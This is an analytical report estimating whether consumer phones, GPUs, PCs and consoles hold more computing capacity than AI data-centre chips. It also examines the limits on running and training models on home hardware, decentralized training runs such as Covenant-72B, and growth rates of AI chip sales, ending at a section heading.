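Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, uses the company's Ascend chips. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that it has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world. SpaceX has been aiming to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100e. If it has reached that size, Horinger has about 100,000 H100e, which would take roughly 130,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, or a fifth of all those sold by the end of 2025 (own arithmetic).

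Colossus 2 has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger, whereas the United States, according to the import data, has about seven times the capacity of China.

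## Do phones and home computers hold more computing power than AI data centres?

On paper, they probably did at the end of 2025. On a middle estimate, consumer devices had a total capacity of about 37 million H100e, compared with 20 million for all the AI chips sold by then. But the consumer figure could be wrong by a factor of two or three, so AI chips may already have been ahead. AI chips' capacity is also growing much faster, and on the middle estimate it overtakes that of consumer devices around the end of 2026.

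### Counting devices

At the end of 2025 there were roughly 5 billion smartphones in use and 20 million AI chips, or about 250 phones for every AI chip. There were also about 75 PCs, 15 discrete GPUs and 15 game consoles per AI chip.

These ratios are falling quickly. There were about 450 phones per AI chip a year earlier, and there will be about 150 by the end of 2026 if companies have sold 32 to 35 million chips by then (own arithmetic).

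The average AI chip at the end of 2025 had the capacity of one H100, about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second. With 250 phones per chip, phones would match AI chips in total capacity if the average phone could do about 8 trillion of these operations per second. At the end of 2026, the average phone would need to do almost 20 trillion to match them.

### How fast is the average phone?

Five billion phones averaging 5 trillion 8-bit operations per second come to 12.6 million H100e. The total is 2.5 million H100e if the average is 1 trillion, and 51 million if it is 20 trillion. TechInsights' lower count of 4.7 billion phones reduces each total by only 6%, so the total depends far more on the average rate than on the number of phones.

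Most published computing speeds are for new or powerful phones. Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek Dimensity 9500* (2025) describes the first phone chip to reach 100 trillion operations per second, released in September 2025. *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (2025) gives 5–7 trillion floating-point operations per second for mobile devices, but considers only devices with AI accelerators. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) averages the chips in each brand's newly made phones. Phones in use are older on average, and often cheaper.

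Dividing the phones in use into groups gives a better average. The fastest group is phones that can run generative models. Makers had shipped 500 million of these by the third quarter of 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global GenAI Smartphone Cumulative Shipments Surpass 500 Million*. These phones made up 36% of all phones shipped in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *GenAI smartphone share to rise to 45 percent of global shipments* (2026), so the last quarter added roughly 110 million. Gartner (2025) put sales at 260 million in 2024 and forecast 369 million for 2025. Both firms' figures imply a total of about 600 million by the end of 2025.

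Apple and Samsung made most of these phones. The middle case is 35 trillion operations per second, Apple's rating for the NPU in the iPhone 15 Pro and iPhone 16. The low case is 12 trillion, about double the 5–7 trillion above, assuming that figure is a 16-bit rate. The high case is 50 trillion, to allow for the newest chips.

The second group is the other iPhones. The two market-research firms' totals imply that between 0.8 and 1.26 billion iPhones are in use. If about 0.3 billion of them belong to the first group, roughly 0.7 billion are left. Apple rated their NPUs at 5 trillion operations per second in 2018, 11 trillion in 2020 and almost 17 trillion in 2022.

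The remaining 3.7 billion phones are the hardest to estimate. Gartner expected only 41% of the basic generative-AI phones sold in 2025 to have an NPU, and older and cheaper phones are even less likely to have one. But some of the 3.7 billion are former top models rated at well over 10 trillion operations per second. The table's rates for this group are guesses. The table gives rates in trillions of operations per second, and the averages and totals are this report's own calculations.

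| Group | Phones | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can run generative models | 0.6 billion | 12 | 35 | 50 |
| Other iPhones | 0.7 billion | 5 | 13 | 16 |
| All other phones | 3.7 billion | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Average of all phones | 5.0 billion | 2.5 | 7.5 | 12 |
| Total in H100e | | 6 million | 19 million | 30 million |

The middle average of 7.5 trillion is almost exactly what phones would need to match the AI chips. In the middle case, the 12% of phones that can run generative models hold more than half of the phones' total capacity.

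Phone makers often don't state the number format behind their ratings. If some of the ratings are for 4-bit numbers or assume sparsity, all three totals are too high.

### Graphics cards, consoles and ordinary PCs

NVIDIA advertises its gaming cards in "AI TOPS", but the number format behind that figure has changed. The RTX 4060's figure is an 8-bit rate with sparsity, twice its dense 8-bit rate. The RTX 5070's is a 4-bit rate with sparsity, four times its dense 8-bit rate. Dividing the RTX 5070's advertised 988 trillion operations per second by the H100's dense 8-bit rate would suggest it has half an H100's computing power, but comparing dense 8-bit rates gives about an eighth. The table gives the dense 8-bit rates of five common cards, in trillions of operations per second (own arithmetic from NVIDIA's specifications).

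| GPU | Advertised AI TOPS | Dense 8-bit rate | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5080 | 1,801 | 450 | 0.23 |
| RTX 5070 | 988 | 247 | 0.12 |
| RTX 4060 (desktop) | 242 | 121 | 0.06 |
| RTX 3060 | none | 102 | 0.05 |
| GTX 1650 | none | about 12 | 0.006 |

The GTX 1650 is so slow because it has no Tensor Cores.

Weighted by their shares in the November 2026 Steam survey, the eight most common GPUs average about 150 trillion. The average for all discrete GPUs is probably lower, because many are in offices or are older than the popular gaming models, and AMD's cards from before 2025 are much slower than NVIDIA's at this kind of arithmetic. A middle estimate of 100 trillion, about the speed of an RTX 3060, seems reasonable, with 50 trillion and 150 trillion as the low and high cases.

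Game consoles add little to the total. Sony rates the PlayStation 5 at 10.3 trillion 32-bit operations per second, which suggests about 20 trillion at 16 bits. Microsoft rates the Xbox Series X at 49 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but the cheaper Series S is only a third as fast. The PlayStation 4, Xbox One and first Switch, which make up about half of the consoles in use, perform 2 trillion or fewer. The average console therefore performs around 10 trillion operations per second.

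That leaves about 1.2 billion PCs without a discrete GPU. *On Harnessing Idle Compute* lists up to 27 trillion floating-point operations per second for laptops such as one with Apple's M3 Pro chip, but few PCs are that fast. Microsoft requires Copilot+ PCs, on sale since 2024, to have an NPU rated at 40 trillion or more. If 5% of these PCs without a discrete GPU had such an NPU and the rest averaged 1 trillion, the average would be about 3 trillion.

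### Adding up the capacity

The table combines these rates with the number of devices. For PCs and consoles, the low and high cases also use the low and high ends of the device counts. The discrete GPU counts are for the end of 2026, but they will have changed little in a year. For AI chips, the low and high cases assume that Epoch AI's estimates for every maker err in the same direction. All totals are this report's own calculations.

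| Devices | Number | Average 8-bit rate (trillions per second) | Low (million H100e) | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 5.0 billion | 2.5 / 7.5 / 12 | 6 | 19 | 30 |
| Discrete GPUs in PCs | 300 million | 50 / 100 / 150 | 6 | 15 | 30 |
| PCs without a discrete GPU | 1.2 billion | 1 / 3 / 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Game consoles | 300 million | 5 / 10 / 17 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3 |
| All consumer devices | 6.8 billion | | 13 | 37 | 68 |
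| AI chips sold by end of 2025 | 20 million | 1,980 | 16 | 20 | 25 |

In every case, phones and discrete GPUs account for at least 85% of consumer computing capacity. AI chips have about twice the capacity of all consoles and ordinary PCs combined, even with the low estimate for AI chips and the high estimate for consumer devices.

It is unclear whether AI chips have more computing power than all consumer devices combined. AI chips are ahead in the low case, but consumer devices have nearly twice as much capacity in the middle case and over three times as much in the high case. AI chips were ahead at the end of 2025 only if phones and discrete GPUs were both near the bottom of their ranges.

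The number format matters as much as the averages. NVIDIA's recent gaming cards do about eight times as many operations at 8 bits as at 32, but an H100 does about 30 times as many. Gaming cards therefore come much closer to an H100 at 32 bits, the format used by games and much scientific software. If discrete GPUs average 100 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, they average about 12.5 trillion at 32 bits, and 300 million of them would total about 3.8 × 10²¹. Twenty million H100s would total 1.3 × 10²¹. Even the 49 million H100e expected by the end of 2026 would total at most 3.3 × 10²¹, and probably much less, because Blackwell chips improved far more at 8 bits than at 32.

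Gaming GPUs alone still have more peak capacity than all AI chips for 32-bit work, but the relevant comparison for AI is 8-bit.

### When AI chips overtake consumer devices

*Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* estimates that the computing power of edge devices, meaning those outside data centres, grows 1.28-fold a year. Growth may be faster in 2026. Counterpoint forecasts that makers will ship 1.08 billion phones that year, 45% of them able to run generative models. At 35 trillion operations per second each, those 486 million phones would add 8.6 million H100e, which is 45% of the middle estimate for all phones in use at the end of 2025. Subtracting the phones they replace makes little difference, because most of those are slow.

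The next table therefore uses two growth rates for consumer devices. For AI chips, it uses Epoch AI's quarterly figures up to 2025 and then assumes that sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year (own arithmetic).

| Case | Consumer capacity, end of 2025 | Crossover if it grows 28% a year | Crossover if it grows 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 million H100e | second quarter of 2025 | second quarter of 2025 |
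| Middle | 37 million | fourth quarter of 2026 | first quarter of 2027 |
| High | 68 million | fourth quarter of 2027 | first quarter of 2028 |

Estimates of the computing power in consumer devices differ by a factor of three to five, but this moves the crossover date by less than three years because AI capacity is growing so quickly. The assumed growth rate for consumer devices changes the date by only about three months. Counting AI chips when they start running rather than when they are sold would delay each crossover date by roughly another three months.

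The later dates depend on AI chip sales continuing to grow 2.5-fold a year. If sales instead stayed at the 10 million H100e per quarter projected for the end of 2026, AI chips would total about 89 million H100e at the end of 2027. This would still exceed the middle case with either growth rate, but would be well below the high case.

### The balance in 2007 and since

Data-centre machines once held a tiny share of the world's computing capacity. In *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, Hilbert and López (2011) estimated that capacity for 1986 to 2007. As in the tables above, they multiplied the number of installed devices by performance, but they tracked each year's devices separately and drew on more than 1,100 sources. They measured computing in instructions per second, mainly because those statistics were available, and considered their computing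 estimates less solid than those for storage and communication.

They divided computers into two groups. General-purpose computers, such as PCs, servers, phones and consoles, do what their users choose. Application-specific computers, a group in which they included GPUs, do a fixed job inside another machine.

Pocket calculators held 41% of general-purpose computing capacity in 1986. PCs held 86% by 2000 and still held about two thirds in 2007, when game consoles had 25% and mobile phones 6%. Hilbert and López found it somewhat surprising that supercomputers never reached 0.5%. The supercomputer share is low partly because the figures measure what machines could do, whether or not anyone was using them. When capacity is weighted by use, the 2007 share rises to 4% for supercomputers and 11% for servers and mainframes.

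GPUs held about 94% of the world's computing capacity in 2007 (own arithmetic). According to *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity* (Hilbert and López, 2012), the total that year was about 2 × 10²⁰ instructions per second. General-purpose computers made up 3% of it, down from 41% in 1986, and GPUs made up 97% of the rest. These GPUs were graphics chips for displays and games, since NVIDIA had only just begun to sell GPUs for other calculations.

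Nobody has repeated the inventory in the same detail, and extending its trends gives implausible results. Application-specific capacity had grown 86% a year, and Vipul Naik used these trends to estimate that the world had between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations per second by early 2014. Grace (2016) tripled this range to allow for two more years of growth. She pointed out that this much hardware would have been worth between 40% and 4,000% of the world's wealth, at about $3 per billion operations per second.

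Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, instead started from spending. Its 2016 estimate assumed that the world spent $300 billion to $1.5 trillion on hardware in 2015, that buyers paid roughly the lowest price per operation and that hardware lasted three years. After allowing for several sources of error, AI Impacts (2016) put the world's computing capacity at 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ operations per second at the end of 2015. The low end comes from the 2007 inventory, because AI Impacts thought capacity was unlikely to have shrunk since then. The estimate implies that capacity grew by at most 25% a year after 2007, a slowdown that Grace couldn't explain. AI Impacts now describes the estimate as out of date.

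AI Impacts' newer estimate, *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), covers only GPUs and Google's TPUs. It multiplied yearly spending on GPUs by the operations per second that a dollar bought that year, then removed GPUs that would have failed, assuming an average life of six years. The result is about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second, mostly at 32-bit precision, with a range of 1.4 to 7.8 × 10²¹. The market reports behind the spending figures are not public, but they probably include GPUs built into phones and PCs. AI Impacts warns that leaving these out would make the total much too low.

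Reaching that total would take about 59 million H100s at 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second each, with a range of 21 to 116 million. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to only 0.4 million H100e of AI chips sold from the start of 2022 to March 2023, less than 1% of the central estimate (own arithmetic). Most of that was A100s and H100s, and an A100 is about 0.3 of an H100 at either 8 or 32 bits, so mixing the two formats has little effect on the comparison. Even with several times as many older AI chips, the total would still have been far below the estimate. Less than three years later, companies had sold 50 times as much AI capacity.

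## Can the computing power in consumer devices be used for AI?

Phones and PCs can run small AI models for their owners, but they add very little to training large models or running them for other people. Most devices have too little memory and can communicate with each other only over slow connections. Phones also overheat, and owners would have to agree to lend their machines.

### Memory size and bandwidth

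The largest open-weight models are far too big for the memory of any gaming card. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Playtech's *Un pasionat de tehnologie a reușit să ruleze un monstru AI* describes a hobbyist who ran a heavily compressed version on a home-built PC. That version still took up about 865 GB, while the PC's two RTX 3090 cards have a total of 48 GB. Most of the model therefore sat in slower memory, and the PC generated 3.11 tokens per second.

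The earlier calculation of an H100's top speed with a single user works for any device:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the parameters read per token

Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token. At the compressed version's 2.5 bits per parameter, that is 32 GB per token, so the hobbyist's PC was reading about 100 GB per second (own arithmetic).

Phones are slower than that. A mid-priced phone with LPDDR5 memory typically moves 32 bits at a time, 6.4 billion times per second, or about 26 GB/s. Samsung's Galaxy S24 Ultra, a top model from 2024, can reach about 77 GB/s. The table applies the formula to three model sizes at 4 bits per parameter (our calculations from the makers' specifications).

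| Device | Bandwidth | 3 billion parameters (1.5 GB) | 8 billion (4 GB) | 70 billion (35 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-priced phone | 26 GB/s | 17 tokens/s | 6 | does not fit |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra | 77 GB/s | 51 | 19 | does not fit |
| RTX 3060 | 360 GB/s | 240 | 90 | does not fit |
| RTX 5070 | 672 GB/s | 448 | 168 | does not fit |
| H100 | 3,350 GB/s | 2,233 | 838 | 96 |

A mid-priced phone with 4 GB of free memory can run an 8-billion-parameter model just about as fast as people read, which is roughly 5 tokens per second.

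Five billion phones at 26 GB/s each would together read memory about twice as fast as 20 million H100s (own arithmetic). But a phone has only one user, while an H100 can batch requests from many. With 50 users at once, an H100's limit for the 8-billion-parameter model would be about 42,000 tokens per second, ignoring the data it also has to read for each conversation.

### Home networks

Several computers can share a model that none of them could hold alone. *Petals*, software from the research collaboration BigScience, lets volunteers each load some of a model's layers and pass the results to the next volunteer. It runs Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, at up to 6 tokens per second. Delays in sending data between the computers probably explain much of this low speed. If each token had to pass through four homes and each transfer took 40 milliseconds, the network could produce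 at most about 6 tokens per second, however fast the graphics cards were (own arithmetic).

Training involves much more traffic. Chips in a data centre normally update each other several times per second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Each update contains one number for every parameter, which comes to 160 GB for a model with 40 billion parameters at 32 bits per number. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts typical home upload speeds at around 60 megabits per second (Mbps). The network link that usually comes with each H100 runs at 400 gigabits per second.

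| Connection | Speed | Time to send one 160 GB update |
|---|---|---|
| Home upload | 60 Mbps | 5.9 hours |
| Data-centre link | 400,000 Mbps | 3.2 seconds |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, took about 235,000 updates to train. If the smaller model needed as many updates, the uploads alone would take about 160 years (own arithmetic). Epoch AI calculates that the uploads and downloads for DeepSeek-V3 itself would take 5,000 years.

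### Battery and heat

Phones have no fans, so they slow down to avoid overheating. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) measured this slowdown by having several devices write the same long essay 20 times, pausing for one second between essays. They used Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model that takes up 0.75 GB at 4 bits per parameter. The table compares their results, in tokens per second, with the limit set by each device's memory bandwidth (own calculation).

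| Device | Bandwidth limit | Fastest essay | Sustained speed | Battery used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 80 | 40.5 | 23.7 | 5% |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra | 102 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 7% |
| Laptop with RTX 4050 | 256 | 138.9 | 131.7 | 12% |

The iPhone was warm by the third essay and had lost more than 40% of its top speed by the end. At that rate of use, a full battery would last less than four hours. The laptop, which has a fan, hardly slowed down. The Galaxy reached only about a tenth of its bandwidth limit and needed a minute and a half to read the 258-token prompt, which shows how much software matters. Each device ran different software, and the Galaxy's settings kept it cool at the cost of speed.

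Better software can reduce the battery drain. According to *EnerInfer* (2026), phones by default run both the NPU and the memory at full speed while a model generates text. The paper's method produced 38% more tokens for the same energy. The back of the phone should also stay below 42°C to be comfortable to hold. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) treats heat as a hardware limit on long sessions and suggests that assistants switch to a smaller model when the phone gets hot.

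These limits matter little for ordinary chat. Generating 5,000 tokens of answers a day would take the iPhone three and a half minutes and about 1.5% of its battery. But software agents that work on long tasks can use far more tokens. Generating a million would take the same phone almost 12 hours and three full charges (own arithmetic).

### Availability and consent

Owners use their devices themselves and switch them off, and many would not want strangers' programs running on them. Companies that rent out idle gaming PCs try to solve this by paying owners and isolating customers' jobs. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* describes two new ones, Far Labs and Evolving Edge, which run jobs in a closed-off environment with limits on memory, storage and network access. Both focus on smaller models. The established platform Salad lists more than 60,000 consumer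 GPUs active each day, or about 0.02% of the world's discrete GPUs (own arithmetic).

Owners have little financial incentive to rent out their GPUs. An RTX 4090 running constantly uses $40 to $50 of electricity per month at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. Salad's prices start at $0.02 per hour, or less than $15 per month before the company takes its share, although the lowest price probably applies to weaker cards that use less power. In 2021, when Salad's network mined cryptocurrency, Tom's Hardware estimated that owners received about 14% of the revenue.

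Owners do respond to better pay. According to a preprint covered by Tom's Hardware, Pearl, a blockchain that claimed to turn cryptocurrency mining into AI work, attracted computing power equivalent to 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs, or about 46,000 H100e (own arithmetic). But according to the preprint, the GPUs were multiplying random numbers and doing no useful AI work.

### What the models on devices can do

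Epoch AI estimates that models small enough to run on one top gaming card match the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Its data end in August 2025, so they don't cover this year's models. The table shows a few of the scores it collected. GPQA Diamond is a test of difficult science questions, MMLU-Pro covers many school and university subjects, and the Artificial Analysis index combines several tests.

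| Model | Released | Parameters | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-4B (Tencent) | August 2025 | 4 billion | 61 | 52 | – |
| gpt-oss-20B (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 22 billion | 62 | 74 | 49 |
| Qwen3 30B (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 31 billion | 71 | 81 | 53 |
| o1-mini (OpenAI, data centre) | September 2024 | not published | 60 | 74 | 43 |
| o1 (OpenAI, data centre) | December 2024 | not published | 75 | 84 | 52 |
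| GPT-5 (OpenAI, data centre) | August 2025 | not published | 85 | 87 | 69 |

Qwen3 30B matched o1 on the combined index less than eight months after o1 came out. It needs about 15 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, plus room for the conversation, so it runs well only on the minority of graphics cards with more than 16 GB.

Hunyuan-4B is small enough to run on a good phone. It matched o1-mini on the science questions but scored 22 points lower on MMLU-Pro, which suggests that its developers concentrated on certain skills. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests, so the gap in everyday use may be longer than 6 to 12 months.

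There seems to be no reliable public figure for the share of AI use that runs on people's own devices. This share would be hard to measure, because a model running on a phone sends no requests that an outsider could count.

### How to train a model over slow connections

Most training over the internet uses a version of DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It reduces the traffic by letting machines work alone for longer:

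1. Each group of machines, often called a node, starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each node trains its own copy on different data for a fixed number of steps, for example 100.
3. Each node works out how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round and sends only that difference.
4. The system averages the differences, uses the average to update the shared model, and starts the next round.

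With 100 steps per round, the nodes exchange 100 times less data than if they synchronised after every step. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning, in which consumer devices train a shared model without handing over their owners' data.

With this method, the copies drift apart while they train separately, which makes their average less useful. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) measured this at speeds close to those of home connections, using eight nodes to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

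| Steps between exchanges | Time spent computing at 100 Mbps | Time spent computing at 200 Mbps | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 53% | 18.7 |
| 500 | 74% | 85% | 22.7 |
| 1,000 | 85% | 92% | 28.2 |

On a 100 Mbps connection, nodes that exchange data every 100 training steps spend most of their time waiting, even when the model is tiny. Exchanging data less often reduces the waiting but makes the model clearly worse. How much worse depends on the set-up. In the original DiLoCo experiments, exchanging data every 500 steps made the model only slightly worse, according to Epoch AI.

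Adding nodes also reduces the model's quality. Epoch AI infers from a 2025 study that going from one node to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in nodes had the same effect, a network of 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to produce an equally good model.

Developers can also shrink each update. Covenant AI, the company behind the largest training run over the internet so far, sends only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, instead of 32 bits for an uncompressed number. That reduces the data by a factor of 64 × 32 ÷ 14 ≈ 146. Each node stores what it did not send and adds it to the next round's changes.

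At that level of compression, the 160 GB update for the 40-billion-parameter model shrinks to 1.1 GB, which a home connection could upload in about two and a half minutes (own arithmetic). Downloads are harder because every node in Covenant AI's system downloads the updates of all the others, so in a network of 10,000 homes each would have to download about 11 TB per round. A central server could combine the updates first, but the combined update would be much larger than any one of them because the homes would send different changes.

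### The largest runs so far

The table lists three models trained over the internet, with Llama 2 for comparison. The number of operations is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens (own arithmetic). The MMLU scores come from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). MMLU is an easier test than MMLU-Pro, and random guessing would score 25% on it.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | MMLU |
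|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta, in a data centre | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Consilience scored no better than guessing on MMLU, and Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presents the run mainly as proof that training at this size works over the internet. Covenant-72B, from March 2026, is the first of the three to match a model of its size trained in a data centre, but that model, Llama 2, was almost three years old by then. Clark (2026), in the newsletter *ImportAI 449*, thought people would have enjoyed Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned now.

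Anyone could join Covenant-72B's training without approval. To guard against cheating, a program tested whether a sample of the submitted updates improved the model. Participants earned rewards through a blockchain called Bittensor. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of 17 in each round.

But each participant needed at least eight B200s rather than a home computer. Eight B200s would cost $264,000 to $336,000 at the prices Epoch AI assumes in its sales estimates (own arithmetic). INTELLECT-1 also ran on data-centre chips, up to 112 H100s at 14 sites. Both runs needed such chips because every node in DiLoCo-style training holds a full copy of the model. At 16 bits per parameter, Covenant-72B's parameters alone take up 144 GB, and training needs several times more memory for intermediate results.

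The connections were probably also much faster than home ones. Lidin and colleagues report that each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, with downloads limited to "500 Mb/s". At 500 megabits per second, downloading about 37 GB of updates from 19 other participants would take ten minutes. The reported time fits much better if the figure is in megabytes, which would cut the download to about 74 seconds (own arithmetic).

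Another company, Pluralis, uses an approach better suited to small devices. It splits the model between nodes, so that no node has to hold all of it, and compresses the data that passes between them by up to 100 times. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis has trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way and another with 7.5 billion through a network of volunteers.

All of these runs are far smaller than frontier training runs. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B's total compute is within the range Epoch AI gave for those runs. Epoch AI also estimated that Covenant-72B's network was about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre, but that figure probably compares the network's peak speed with 30% of the data centre's. Using peak speed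 for both would give a factor closer to 1,000 (own arithmetic).

Covenant AI had plans for a trillion-parameter model on its network by April 2026, according to *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post by the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz.

The same methods may help large companies more than volunteers. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, describes a version in which each group of chips keeps working when another fails. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with failures, chips split into eight groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training. The team also trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on Google's own chips, and these performed about as well as conventionally trained models. A later run trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four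 American regions over links of 2–5 gigabits per second, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Those links are 30 to 80 times as fast as a home upload.

Large companies could use such methods to spread one training run over several sites when no single site has enough electricity. Epoch AI outlines a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, but expects developers to build larger single sites first.

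### Could consumer hardware matter more?

Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that no fundamental technical obstacle prevents volunteers from training AI models together. Pluralis has a commercial interest in such training, but Epoch AI also thinks that slow connections won't stop much larger runs. The compute used in the largest training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, runs over the internet would catch up in about five and a half years.

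Epoch AI doubts that they will, because the networks would need far more hardware than they have ever attracted. The best precedent is Folding@home, which uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move. In 2020, when many people joined to help COVID-19 research, it peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. A hundred days at that speed would provide about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4 and about 40 times the amount used to train Covenant-72B.

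At its peak, Folding@home had the computing power of only about 200,000 of today's average discrete GPUs, or less than 0.1% of all discrete GPUs (own arithmetic). This could mean that there is plenty of room to grow, or that very few owners would take part even in a global emergency. Folding@home's work was also easier to spread across many computers, since each could work on its own piece of a simulation without constantly exchanging data with the others.

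Bitcoin shows that paying people can attract much more hardware than relying on volunteers. Epoch AI values the machines and buildings behind it at about $30 billion, roughly the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre, but most of that money went into specialised mining machines rather than home computers. Epoch AI concludes from these precedents that the networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but won't catch up with the frontier this decade.

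Consumer hardware also does less computing per watt. An RTX 5070 does about 1 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each watt of rated power, an H100 about 2.8 trillion and a B200 about 5 trillion. A million RTX 5070s would have a peak capacity of about 125,000 H100e. If the quality penalty for extra nodes kept growing at the same rate, the cards would train a model only as well as about 8,000 H100s in one data centre, even if the model fitted on each card (own arithmetic). Nobody has tested the penalty near that scale.

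Even modest networks could matter for regulation, because training spread over many small sites would be harder to monitor than training in large data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, notes that large data centres are attractive to regulators because they are easy to detect and few companies own them.

Home computers are more promising for generating text than for training on it. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem, and a program scores them to guide updates to the model. The machines generating attempts hardly need to communicate with each other and can use a version of the model that is a few updates old. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes this way for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, and the nodes generating attempts used four times as much compute as those doing the training, according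 to Epoch AI.

A model of that size takes up 16 GB at 4 bits, so a home computer would need a card with about 24 GB. If 2% of discrete GPUs have that much memory, there are about 6 million such cards. If 1% of their owners took part, the network would have 60,000 cards, as many as Salad has. Depending on the model of card, they would provide 9,000 to 20,000 H100e at peak, or about 1% of the capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 (own arithmetic).

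## How fast is AI computing capacity growing?

The computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. Other published rates range from 2.3-fold to 6-fold a year. These rates cover different years, some are for new sales and others for all chips sold so far, and one uses a different measure of capacity.

### Sales or stock, and over which years

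Epoch AI publishes nearly all of the widely quoted growth rates. The table lists the recent ones, with doubling times calculated for this report using the standard formula.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | What grew | Period | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 7.0 months | Capacity sold per quarter | 2022 to late 2025 | January 2026 |
| 3.0-fold | 7.6 months | Stock | 2025 | May 2026 |
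| 2.7-fold | 8.4 months | Capacity newly installed in a year | 2025 against 2024 | May 2026 |
| about 6-fold | 4.6 months | Capacity sold per quarter | 2023 | October 2026 |
| 2.5-fold | 9.1 months | Capacity sold per quarter | 2024 to mid-2026 | October 2026 |
| 2.6-fold | 8.7 months | Stock | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | November 2026 |

The January figure is the easiest to misread because Epoch AI introduces it as growth in "total available computing capacity", which sounds like the stock. Its researchers calculated it by fitting an exponential trend to the H100e sold each quarter, so it measures growth in sales. Their 90% interval is 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold.

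The newer rate of 2.5-fold is just below that interval because it leaves out 2023. Epoch AI links that year's surge to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to sales of the H100. The next table shows the surge in sales by NVIDIA and Google, the only makers that Epoch AI's January data cover before 2024. We added up the quarterly figures, which are in millions of H100e.

| Quarter | Sold | Sold a year earlier | Growth |
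|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2023 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 5.9-fold |
| January–March 2024 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 5.9-fold |
| April–June 2024 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 3.4-fold |
| July–September 2024 | 1.02 | 0.39 | 2.6-fold |
| October–December 2024 | 1.52 | 0.53 | 2.9-fold |
| January–March 2025 | 2.14 | 0.69 | 3.1-fold |
| April–June 2025 | 2.52 | 0.82 | 3.1-fold |
| July–September 2025 | 3.17 | 1.02 | 3.1-fold |

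Sales grew slowly before the surge, with NVIDIA's rising from 71,000 H100e in the second quarter of 2022 to 77,000 in the fourth. The 3.3-fold average combines a nearly flat year, a year of very rapid growth and two years of around 2.5-fold to 3-fold growth, so it doesn't describe any of them well.

According to an older Epoch AI figure, the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. This figure covers only one chipmaker and includes several years before the AI boom.

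### How the growth of the stock falls towards the growth of sales

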